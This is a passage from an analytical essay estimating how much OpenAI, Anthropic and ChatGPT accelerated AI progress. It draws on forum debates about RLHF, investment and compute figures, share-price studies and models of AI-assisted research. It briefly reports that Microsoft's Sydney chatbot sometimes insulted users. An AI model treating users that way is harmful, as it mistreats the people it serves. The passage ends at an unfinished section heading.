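That knowledge was also a spillover, and it is especially easy to miss. If OpenAI persuaded its rivals to train larger models, a regression like the one by Mertens and colleagues attributes the resulting progress to compute rather than to OpenAI's influence. One developer could therefore have made a very large contribution even if a study finds that compute drove most progress at the frontier.

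### Did OpenAI bring advanced AI closer, or only language models?

The estimates of OpenAI's overall effect come mostly from arguments on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum between people who worry about the dangers of AI. They want to know whether OpenAI has left the world less time to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

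In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) wrote that OpenAI had done more good than harm, mainly because its products let the public see what AI could do and discuss the risks in concrete terms. Commenters replied that the public would eventually have become alarmed without OpenAI, perhaps at the same stage of AI's development, whereas the race that the company set off might not have happened otherwise.

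Two commenters on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* gave estimates that seem to contradict each other. One guessed that without OpenAI, it would have taken another three to seven years for anyone to develop something like ChatGPT, but described the range as "just my eyeballing" and asked for better estimates. The other thought that Google and others were probably only about six months away from releasing similar products.

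The two estimates differ mostly in when OpenAI is removed. The six-month estimate is for a world without OpenAI's releases of 2022 and 2023 but with the technology that existed by then, including Google's. The estimate of three to seven years is for a world without two earlier decisions: to scale GPT-2 up into GPT-3, and to train models on people's ratings of their answers. The commenter thought few organisations could have made either decision and fewer still would have. Both estimates could be right. OpenAI may have been hard to replace in 2019 but easy to replace by late 2022, partly because its earlier work had shown others what to do.

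The upper end of the second estimate is still probably too long. DeepMind researchers had worked with OpenAI on training from human ratings as early as 2017, and Google and Microsoft were also building larger models. Seven years after ChatGPT's actual release would be the end of 2029. For the world to have waited that long, several rich companies with the right design and growing budgets would all have had to miss an obvious opportunity.

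Even a correct estimate for language models does not settle how much sooner AGI will arrive. The commenter who gave the longer estimate described two deliberately extreme cases. In the first, AGI arrives once computing power is cheap enough, regardless of work on methods. OpenAI would then have brought language models forward without changing the date of AGI, giving the world an earlier warning and more time to study the technology. In the second, the price of computing power is irrelevant and progress is a series of discoveries, each depending on the last. OpenAI would then have made some of the discoveries early, so everything after them, including AGI, would also come early.

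The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second case, with language models arriving a fairly predictable time before AGI because they are useful enough to drive its development. Another participant replied that most AI safety research done before language models existed would have been wasted, so an earlier start might have been worthwhile even if AGI also came earlier. This reply bears on whether OpenAI did good or harm, but it does not change the size of the speed-up.

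The evidence on compute and methods fits neither extreme, since some methods pay off only with a lot of compute. The formula for a delayed boom gives a rough idea of what lies between. Suppose language models had come five years later, that effective compute grows fivefold a year once they exist, and that it would have grown twofold a year without them. OpenAI then brought later levels of AI forward by

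$$5\left(1-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 5}\right)\approx 2.8 \text{ years}.$$

The growth rates are invented, and the slower one is harder to estimate. In a later debate about the founders of Anthropic, one participant argued that progress would have been faster after a delay because chips would have been cheaper by then. Another said that chips had improved so quickly partly because language models created demand for them. If the second is right, the slower growth rate should be lower and OpenAI's effect larger.

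The essayist Scott Alexander guesses that if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had never existed, the leading companies might be Google, Meta and Baidu, and they might be one to five years behind where the field is now. This is an estimate of the three companies' joint but-for contribution, so it can't be used to work out what any one of them contributed. Alexander also thinks that discussion of AI's dangers inspired the companies' founders, so a fair comparison would have to remove that discussion too. Lewis's rule would avoid this by removing only the companies and leaving the discussion in place, but then it is hard to say what the worried and ambitious people it inspired would have done instead.

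### Anthropic and the three to five months

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and some of them had led the work on GPT-3. Crediting the people who built GPT-3, rather than the company that paid for the work, would therefore move part of OpenAI's apparent contribution to Anthropic's founders.

The best-known estimate of Anthropic's own effect came from a discussion in June 2023. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) argued that an AI company that cared about safety could do a lot of good without speeding up AI much, as long as it never released anything more advanced than its competitors already had. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and had a significant stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

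A commenter disagreed, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic offered more capable models than anyone else and that Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. In the commenter's view, pressure from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it otherwise would have, and OpenAI now had to compete with Anthropic's latest model, which could read far longer documents. The commenter guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had brought AGI three to five months closer and had led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared.

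Karnofsky replied that it was a big leap from a product arriving some months early to AGI arriving early by the same amount. The commenter answered that the months saved on a product were, if anything, a minimum for the months saved on AGI, because an early release attracts money, researchers and chip orders sooner, and better AI then helps develop the next generation.

Karnofsky imagined that OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but released GPT-4 on the same date. Research would have continued, and the most important developers already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and earned just as much. The timing of ChatGPT mattered little if investors respond to how capable the best visible AI is, but it mattered more if the rate of investment depends on how long ago the excitement began. Karnofsky expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

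Karnofsky's argument is stronger. The effects the commenter lists, such as new investors and bigger chip orders, would all have followed a later release too. The formula for a delayed boom therefore applies, and the early release sped up AI by at most the number of months it saved on the product. To justify a higher estimate, the commenter would have to show that the early release made the boom stronger.

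A weaker part of the commenter's estimate, which Karnofsky only touched on, is the assumption that OpenAI hurried because of Anthropic in particular. Karnofsky thought that with so many companies competing, OpenAI would have felt pressure even without any one of them. The right evidence would be dated records of what OpenAI's managers feared when they chose release dates, and the commenter offered none.

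Commenters in the two forum debates also disagree about how serious a rival Google was. If Google was six months from its own release, OpenAI's releases sped up AI only slightly, but Google could also have created the pressure that the commenter credits to Anthropic. If Google wasn't a serious rival, both OpenAI and Anthropic deserve more credit. To be consistent, assessments of the two companies must make the same assumption about Google.

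### When AI does the research

Developers now use their own models for AI research, which makes the models another candidate for credit. Anthropic estimates the share of its research that its model Claude "leads", but this estimate doesn't measure speed. Anthropic has a separate test for whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Suppose Claude leads a quarter of a company's research. If that quarter takes no human time, and researchers' time is the only thing that limits progress, the same staff can finish $1/(1-0.25)\approx 1.33$ times as much research. If checking Claude's work takes half as long as doing it would have taken, the figure falls to 1.14. If everyone is waiting for chips to run experiments on, the figure is close to 1. If Claude's quarter consists of experiments that nobody would have run otherwise, Claude accounts for a lot of output but progress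 hardly changes.

The share of research that AI leads can also understate the speed-up. An assistant that leads no research but lets every researcher work twice as fast doubles research output, even though its share is zero. So neither this share nor the share of code that AI writes sets an upper or lower limit on the speed-up.

A sustained, AI-attributable twofold speed-up is a better thing to test for, but it is much harder to establish. The speed-up must last longer than one good year, and AI must have caused it. A developer may also have bought more chips and hired more people, and its progress might have doubled for those reasons. Isolating AI's effect therefore requires estimating how fast the developer would have progressed without it, and there is no otherwise identical developer working without AI to compare with.

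Doubling researchers' productivity would also not double the pace of AI. On the lower of the two estimates above, methods account for 42% of the growth in effective compute, so doubling their contribution would speed up that growth by only 42%, unless developers also got more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such gains could keep progress accelerating by themselves. In their basic model, better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next methods. They describe the strength of each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ for the rate at which it improves, and $C$ for AI capability. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or compute, if

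$$\varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\,\varepsilon_{C, A} > 1.$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It can be low because people find the easy ideas first, and studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found it well below 1. The second term is AI's help with discovery. Suppose the first term is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The total is $0.5+0.8\times0.5=0.9$, which is below 1, so growth would gradually slow if staff and compute stopped growing.

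Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch index and calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

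Nine per cent per point is below the threshold, but at 14 points a year it would compound to a 3.3-fold rise in research productivity over a year. That is hard to reconcile with the frontier's steady rate of improvement over the same period, unless other things were holding research back or the engineers overestimated how much AI helped. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including chips for experiments, chips to run AI researchers, good data, and human judgement about what to try. They also point out that even if AI can do all of the research, progress may not take off, because the difficulty of making discoveries could grow faster than AI's ability to make them.

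AI tools may have contributed to progress even if they fail the test. In the example with a total of 0.9, progress slows only once outside inputs stop growing, and in the real world those inputs are growing very quickly. Until they stop, AI tools can still help later models arrive sooner. Any credit the tools get overlaps with the credit given to the company that built them and the supplier of the chips they run on.

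Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research budgets between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The last figure is another output share and would need the same caution. A developer could learn more by withholding its newest model from a random half of its research teams and comparing how much each half achieved. That comparison would still miss some of the model's effect, because the teams without it would soon be using methods the other teams had found with it.

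## How consumer products can speed up AI, and the evidence that they did

A chatbot can speed up AI only indirectly, by changing what developers, investors and researchers do. Each way it might do this should leave different evidence.

### From a product to better models

The most obvious way consumer products can speed up AI is by earning revenue, which pays for chips and researchers. If this effect is important, research spending should rise after revenue does, and should rise most at the companies that earn most. Epoch AI reports something like this at OpenAI and Anthropic, where fast-growing revenue and funding have let both companies expand their computing power faster than the world total. The frontier can therefore advance even if chip production doesn't speed up, because the leading developers can take a larger share of the supply until they already use most of it.

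However, serving customers also takes chips. According to Epoch figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI's spending on computing power rose from \$5.8 billion in 2024 to \$16.3 billion in 2025. The part spent on research and development roughly doubled, from \$4 billion to \$8.3 billion, while the cost of running models for users rose from \$1.8 billion to \$8 billion. A popular product that loses money could slow research unless investors cover the loss.

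Investors often fund companies based on the revenue they expect. If a consumer product's success raised those expectations, funding and chip orders should have risen soon afterward, and by more than the technology's known progress would explain.

A product may also frighten competitors into doing more AI research. Useful evidence of this would be dated records of rivals increasing their research budgets or starting larger training runs after the product's release. A rival that releases an existing model early gives the public a product sooner but does not advance the frontier.

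A famous product would speed up research through recruitment by drawing people in from other fields, so moves between AI companies are not evidence of this effect. Fortune (2025) reports that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers left for Meta's new laboratory and for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief. They may have taken useful methods with them, but OpenAI lost their work.

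Finally, developers can train later models on what users type and how they rate the answers, but a lack of chatbot conversations doesn't seem to be the main thing limiting them. If consumers' data were a large advantage, the developer with the most users should get the best models from the same compute. OpenAI has far more consumers than Anthropic, yet Anthropic had the highest score on Epoch's index in November 2026. The gains from reasoning models have also come mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answers without users. This evidence isn't decisive, since Anthropic may learn a lot from the programmers who use its models.

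### Why a bigger market can bring more invention

The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966 that people invent largely for profit, so a larger market attracts more invention. His claim is hard to test because a better product also attracts more customers.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this problem by studying drugs. As the American baby-boom generation aged, the market shrank for drugs that mainly young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take. No scientific discovery caused either change. They compared these shifts with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved in each category. A 1% larger potential market came with about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and 4–6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market.

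The fourfold response sounds implausibly large because it is measured against "potential" market size, which reflects only changes in population and income and holds each age group's spending habits fixed. Actual sales rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales.

Their model explains why sales should matter. Suppose the company with the best drug of some type earns a profit of $\pi$ a year until someone discovers a better one. Each dollar that others spend on research succeeds at a rate $\delta$, and together they succeed at a rate of $n$ discoveries a year. With interest rate $r$, being the leader is worth

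$$V = \frac{\pi}{r+n}.$$

Companies keep adding research until the last dollar only just pays for itself, which means $\delta V = 1$. Putting the two equations together gives

$$n = \delta\pi - r.$$

A larger market raises $\pi$ and so leads to more discoveries. This effect is limited because faster discovery shortens the time a leader has to earn profits.

The size of the response is less certain. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues) found that a 1% larger market brought only about 0.25% more new drugs. If the market doubled, a proportional response would double the number of new drugs, but this later estimate implies a rise of only 19%. Applying either figure to AI would be rash.

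The timing also differs. Drug companies can foresee an ageing population, and Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that they begin research 10 to 20 years ahead, whereas hardly anyone could have planned for ChatGPT's popularity in this way.

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a feedback loop that applies to AI better than to drugs. They studied "general-purpose technologies" such as the steam engine and the semiconductor. Many industries use these technologies, which keep improving and make it worthwhile for those industries to invent things of their own. Better chips make new applications profitable, and those applications increase demand for chips, which pays for further improvements.

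When an application leads to better chips, its maker gets only part of the benefit, because the chips also help everyone else. Chip makers likewise get only part of the value of the applications. Both sides therefore invest less than would be best for them jointly, and the technology tends to develop too slowly.

An early product with an eager market can therefore matter out of proportion to its sales, as video games did for graphics chips. In an example with invented numbers, 10% more investment in applications improves the underlying technology by 5%, and a 10% better technology raises investment in applications by 6%. An initial 10% increase in investment then grows to $10/(1-0.5\times0.6)\approx 14.3\%$, and the technology improves by 7.1% instead of 5%.

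The feedback would amplify a push from any source, including a coding tool for businesses or a government contract. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point to American military and space agencies as important early buyers of semiconductors. So their theory explains how a consumer product *could* speed up AI, but gives consumers no special role.

### ChatGPT and the rush to respond

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025). The *New York Times* article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* reported that it had more than 30 million users after two months. The programmer Simon Willison, in a piece with the same title, considers that figure more reliable than the widely repeated estimate of 100 million. The *Times* also reported that ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI, which had released it mainly to avoid being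 upstaged by other companies.

If OpenAI's managers were right to fear that a rival would soon release a similar chatbot, ChatGPT made much less difference to the pace of AI than its fame suggests. Their fear is only indirect evidence, though, because they could not see inside other laboratories. They also didn't expect ChatGPT to be a hit, so a rival's chatbot might not have become one either.

Google responded quickly to ChatGPT. Within three weeks, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved staff from research, trust and safety and other departments to build AI products in time for a conference in May, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that he also brought the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings. The Decoder adds that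 Google wanted generative AI, which produces text or images, in every service with more than a billion users within months. These articles mostly repeat a few *New York Times* and Bloomberg stories, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard ran on LaMDA, a model Google had first shown in 2021, so the launch did not directly advance the frontier. Moving researchers to product work may even have slowed Google's research for a while. The merger of Google's two main AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 is a more plausible example of consumer products affecting research. Pichai said the merger would speed up Google's work on AI, though Google might have merged them eventually anyway.

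Microsoft seems to have reacted even more strongly. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* lists Microsoft's \$10 billion investment in OpenAI among the consequences of ChatGPT's success. KubeDojo's *The Product Shock* recounts that Microsoft also showed a version of Bing that used a newer OpenAI model on 7 February.

But Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and the technology site The Information reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, that they were already in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT may have made the deal larger or quicker, but it can't have been the only cause. Ten weeks was also too short to plan the new Bing from scratch.

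In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared his own "code red" because Google's Gemini was catching up, and Fortune reports that he promised staff a new reasoning model the following week. A model a week from release has already been through most of its training, so the pressure was again on the release date. The episode also shows that any strong competitor can create this kind of pressure, not only ChatGPT.

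### Did the money arrive?

If ChatGPT opened investors' wallets, private investment in AI should have jumped in 2023. The figures from Stanford HAI show a fall:

| Year | Private AI investment worldwide | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | \$145.4 billion | |
| 2022 | \$113.0 billion | −22% |
| 2023 | \$104.3 billion | −8% |
| 2024 | \$151.5 billion | +45% |
| 2025 | \$344.7 billion | +128% |

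AI investment did not pass its 2021 level until 2024, but it might have fallen further without ChatGPT. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and start-ups of most kinds found it harder to raise money.

Investors also shifted money within AI toward generative AI. The 2024 edition of the same index put investment in generative AI at \$25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times as much as in 2022. That shift probably mattered more for frontier AI than the total invested in AI. The much larger rise in 2025 is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, since by then investors had also seen GPT-4, reasoning models and AI systems that write software.

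The large cloud companies spend far more than start-ups. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since early 2023, to nearly \$500 billion in 2025. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch.

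However, measuring from early 2023 makes the growth in capital spending look faster, because Amazon and Meta both cut theirs that year. Amazon did so after building too many warehouses during the pandemic. According to the chart site Voronoi, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent \$23.8 billion in 2015 and \$94.2 billion in 2020, a rise of about 32% a year. At that rate they would have spent \$283 billion in 2024, but they spent \$224 billion.

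Their spending did not clearly exceed the old trend until 2025, when the trend would have given about \$373 billion and Epoch's figure was almost \$500 billion. Epoch's figure includes Oracle, but Oracle is too small to account for the difference. The old trend might not have continued, and data centres for AI may have replaced other projects within the same budgets. But the most dramatic growth came more than two years after ChatGPT, which is rather late for a reaction to the chatbot alone.

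### Did training compute grow any faster?

Money matters here only if it buys progress, so the most direct test is how fast the training compute of frontier models has grown. Epoch AI finds that this compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Epoch fits a single growth rate to the whole period, which includes nearly three years before ChatGPT's release.

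Comparing three well-known models gives a rough check on whether growth in training compute accelerated. GPT-3 took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train in 2020, GPT-4 about $2.1\times10^{25}$, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, about $5\times10^{26}$. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between the first two and 3.9-fold a year between the last two. These figures show no acceleration, but they are too uncertain to rule out a moderate one. If GPT-4's true figure is at the low end of Epoch's interval, the rates become 3.2-fold and 5.9-fold.

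Earlier studies don't show a clear break either. Epoch AI reported in 2022 that the largest models had grown more slowly from 2016 onwards, and Andrew Lohn found a slowdown after about 2017. Epoch later changed its definition of a frontier model and got a noticeably faster trend. Because the measured growth rate depends so much on which models are included, a small change in the trend around November 2022 would be hard to detect.

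Products could have made a difference even if compute grew at a steady rate, because each step of that growth costs more than the last. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. At that rate, a company that paid \$100 million for a leading machine in 2022 would need \$800 million for one in 2025 and \$3.2 billion in 2027. A rich company might spend \$100 million out of curiosity, but probably not \$3.2 billion. Without a successful product like ChatGPT, growth in compute might have slowed down.

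This is the best argument for a large effect, and the compute data can't show whether it is right. Google could have afforded to continue, since its parent company made a profit of about \$60 billion in 2022, but it might not have wanted to.

The supply of chips comes closest to showing a break in trend. Epoch AI reports that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since. It links the surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100, a new Nvidia chip. The H100 is roughly three times as fast as the chip it replaced, so if customers had bought the same number of chips as before, the added capacity would still have tripled. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everything else would then account for the remaining growth, about a doubling in the number of chips.

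Epoch's index began to rise faster roughly a year after the surge, about when new data centres might well have led to better models. But the arrival of reasoning models explains the faster rise at least as well, and much of the new capacity went to companies that weren't training frontier models.

### What share prices can show

Economists have studied ChatGPT's release most carefully through *event studies*, which compare share prices just before and just after some news. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks ChatGPT could help people do more efficiently. It combined these judgements into scores for 923 occupations, then scored American firms by their staff's occupations.

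In the two weeks after the release, shares in the fifth of firms with the most exposed staff returned 0.44 percentage points more per day than shares in the fifth with the least, almost 5% in total. The two groups' trends had not obviously differed beforehand. The gap did not close afterwards, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms. This is good evidence that investors changed their minds about something in those weeks.

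Investors mostly changed their minds about labour costs. Eisfeldt and colleagues conclude that exposed firms gained value because AI could replace some of their workers' tasks. Share prices, like profits, are a poor guide to the pace of AI, since competition may force firms to pass the benefit of better models on to customers.

Event studies also measure how much an event surprised investors, not whether something else would soon have had the same effect. Suppose that, without ChatGPT, a rival would have released an equally convincing chatbot three months later. The same shares would then have risen by 5% in March 2023 instead of December 2022. ChatGPT's lasting effect on them would be close to zero, but the event study would still have recorded the full 5%.

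Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is a neater experiment, because the data-protection regulator imposed it for reasons unrelated to the state of the technology. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes a study which found that more exposed Italian firms did worse than less exposed ones during the ban, so access to ChatGPT was worth something to them. However, a ban of about a month in one country was too limited to change the pace of AI.

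Later evidence suggests that investors can react to a model release without a hit product. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 frontier model releases, including Meta's Llama 3.1, which any developer could download. Firms whose shares had recently moved most closely with AI use outperformed the others around the release dates.

Nvidia's share price is more closely tied to AI development, since it reflects the chips that investors expect developers to buy. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Nvidia's shares rose 150% and Meta's 142% in the months after ChatGPT's release. But GPT-4 was also released in those months, and Meta was recovering from a long slump. A higher share price also helps a company expand only if the company sells shares or feels confident enough to invest more.

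### What else happened that winter

GPT-4 is the hardest of these events to separate from ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training it by August 2022, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. It came out on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, and would surely have impressed investors even without an earlier chatbot. The two releases were too close together for us to separate their effects using yearly figures for investment or capital spending.

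Other generative products were popular too. Fortune described ChatGPT at the time as part of a wave that included the image generators Midjourney and Lensa. Investors were already funding such products before ChatGPT's release. In October 2022, Stability AI, which backed a free image generator, and Jasper, which sold a writing tool based on OpenAI's models, each raised more than \$100 million at a valuation of at least \$1 billion.

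We also can't compare our world with one that never had ChatGPT. Hornbeck and Rotemberg could compare American counties that gained more from railroads with counties that gained less, but ChatGPT reached every major developer at once. One could compare investment in generative AI with investment in another field, such as self-driving cars, which would at least remove the effect of interest rates. But this would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect if the money came from the other field. If investors move \$10 billion from self-driving cars to generative AI, the gap between the two fields changes by \$20 billion, while total investment in AI stays the same.

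### Consumers or firms?

Much of the money that now pays for frontier models comes from businesses, although people often credit ChatGPT with it. OpenAI did depend on consumers at first. It began selling ChatGPT Plus in February 2023 for \$20 a month, and its finance chief Sarah Friar said in October 2024 that consumer subscriptions brought in about three-quarters of its revenue. Fortune reports that OpenAI predicted nearly \$10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT for 2025, out of a total that other press reports put at about \$13 billion. Some of that \$10 billion comes from companies that buy ChatGPT subscriptions for their staff.

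Anthropic, by contrast, grew mainly by selling to businesses. Reuters reported in October 2025 that business customers provided about 80% of its revenue. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed \$5 billion. More than \$500 million of that came from Claude Code, a programming tool that had been on general sale for only a few months.

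Stanford HAI puts annualised revenue by early 2026 at \$25 billion for OpenAI and \$19 billion for Anthropic. If businesses still provided a quarter of OpenAI's revenue and 80% of Anthropic's, they were paying about \$21 billion of the \$44 billion total, or roughly half. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed \$65 billion by the end of July 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's was near \$70 billion. With the same shares, businesses would still be paying about half, and the true proportion is probably higher because OpenAI has been selling more to them.

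Some of this business revenue may still be due to ChatGPT. Many employees tried it at home before their employers bought anything, and it helped convince managers that language models were worth paying for. But Microsoft's GitHub had been selling Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on an OpenAI model, since June 2022. So a market for AI that writes software existed before ChatGPT, and programmers would have noticed better models without it.

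Consumers' payments probably mattered most in 2023 and 2024, before business sales took off, but even then they didn't cover the cost of the research. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about \$3.7 billion, according to press reports, while its computing power alone cost \$5.8 billion, and investors paid the difference. In those years ChatGPT probably sped up AI more by convincing investors that a large market was coming than by selling subscriptions.

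## How much sooner did ChatGPT make advanced AI arrive? A dispute worked through

If ChatGPT sped up AI mainly by changing investors' minds, we can describe its effect by how much investment it added and how many weeks sooner that money made advanced AI arrive. Few people have tried to estimate both. The most explicit attempt is an early 2023 argument on the forum LessWrong, mainly between Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI two years earlier, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum.

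### Why a training method was at issue

The argument began when Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, this became the central method for adapting leading language models after their initial training.

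Christiano had worked on RLHF to make AI safer, but a model that does what people want is also easier to sell. Critics therefore suspected that safety researchers had sped up AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes the same complaint about much AI safety work.

Christiano thought that RLHF had made little commercial difference so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling, given ChatGPT's recent success. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and gave it at least half the credit for ChatGPT's effect.

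Comparing two other OpenAI models gives a rough sense of how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One commenter found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. Another, who used the models most days, noticed a bigger jump from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 than from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. These comparisons don't isolate RLHF's effect, since OpenAI may have changed the training text too. Some people also count training on highly rated outputs as RLHF, and by that definition neither model would have existed without it.

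Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which sometimes insulted users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the next-best method had produced something Habryka considered commercially unviable. A reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* blamed poor training instead, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that even text-davinci-002 did not.

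They also disagreed about whether someone else would have used RLHF. Christiano thought that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and asked for examples from companies that Christiano's circle had not influenced. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before Christiano took over the team, was a co-author of Sparrow, so it was not an independent discovery of RLHF.

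The answer affects how much credit RLHF's inventors deserve, but not how much ChatGPT sped up AI in total.

### Ten billion dollars, out of how much?

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as an extra \$10 billion of investment, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka worked through it as follows:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 would be \$200–500 billion, with about \$100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest coming from companies like Google and Microsoft.
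- Investment could vary by about 50% from year to year, or \$100–250 billion.
- About half of that variation, \$50–125 billion, would depend on which products succeeded.
- ChatGPT's \$10 billion would be 20% of the lower figure or 8% of the higher one.

Habryka thought even 40% would not be crazy for the most successful AI product in years. When he saw an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. That may have been hasty, since the *New York Times* gave a figure of more than 30 million, which Willison considers more reliable.

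Another commenter thought the totals were too high. If four large companies each spent \$50 billion, and every \$300,000 salary came with \$600,000 of equipment, each company would have about 55,000 people working on AI, or between a quarter and half of its staff. The commenter suggested a total of \$50 billion for all the major companies.

Habryka's guess for start-ups was very good, since Stanford HAI recorded \$104 billion of private AI investment in 2023. His upper figure for large companies, \$400 billion, was too high. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly \$150 billion on buildings and equipment that year, including Amazon's warehouses, and perhaps \$200 billion on research and development of all kinds. Even if all of that had gone to AI, the total would have been less than his figure.

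The extra \$10 billion is harder to find in the spending figures. Habryka expected most of it to come from Google's budget and the wider industry. But capital spending by Google's parent company barely rose in 2023, from \$31.5 billion to \$32.3 billion, before jumping to \$52.5 billion in 2024. Google may have moved money to AI from other projects, but the total does not show a large immediate response. Investment in generative AI start-ups did rise by about \$22 billion in 2023, so \$10 billion is possible if ChatGPT caused nearly half of that increase.

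### Can so many causes each matter this much?

Christiano objected that ChatGPT was only one of several influences on investment, including OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the Transformer and the release of GPT-3. He argued that if each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, together they would explain far more than 100% of the variation in investment.

He then corrected his own objection. If causes are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the total, but their effect sizes don't add up in the same way. *Variance* measures how widely a quantity varies, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, is roughly the size of a typical departure from the average.

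Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of \$100 billion. In billions of dollars, its variance is $100^2 = 10{,}000$. A cause that moves investment up or down by \$10 billion, with equal probability, has a variance of $10^2 = 100$. One hundred independent causes of this kind therefore account for all of the variance:

$$100 \times 10^2 = 100^2.$$

Each cause explains only 1% of the variance, but its effect is a tenth of the standard deviation. The hundred effects add up to \$1,000 billion if we ignore their direction, but most of the increases and decreases cancel out. Similarly, someone who bets \$10 on each of a hundred coin tosses will typically end up about \$100 ahead or behind, even though they bet \$1,000 in total.

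The correction makes Habryka's \$10 billion estimate easier to defend. If his \$100–250 billion is a standard deviation, and products account for half of the variance, their part has a standard deviation of \$71–177 billion. An effect of \$10 billion would account for only 0.3–2% of the variance due to products. But if he believed that ChatGPT accounted for 8–20% of it, he should have estimated its effect at \$32–50 billion. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the maths slightly wrongly.

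The rule applies only to independent causes, and several of Christiano's examples depend on one another. Without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-3 or ChatGPT. A commenter also pointed out that but-for contributions can add up to more than the total. So a long list of other causes doesn't refute the \$10 billion estimate, and the variance calculation doesn't support it.

### From dollars to weeks

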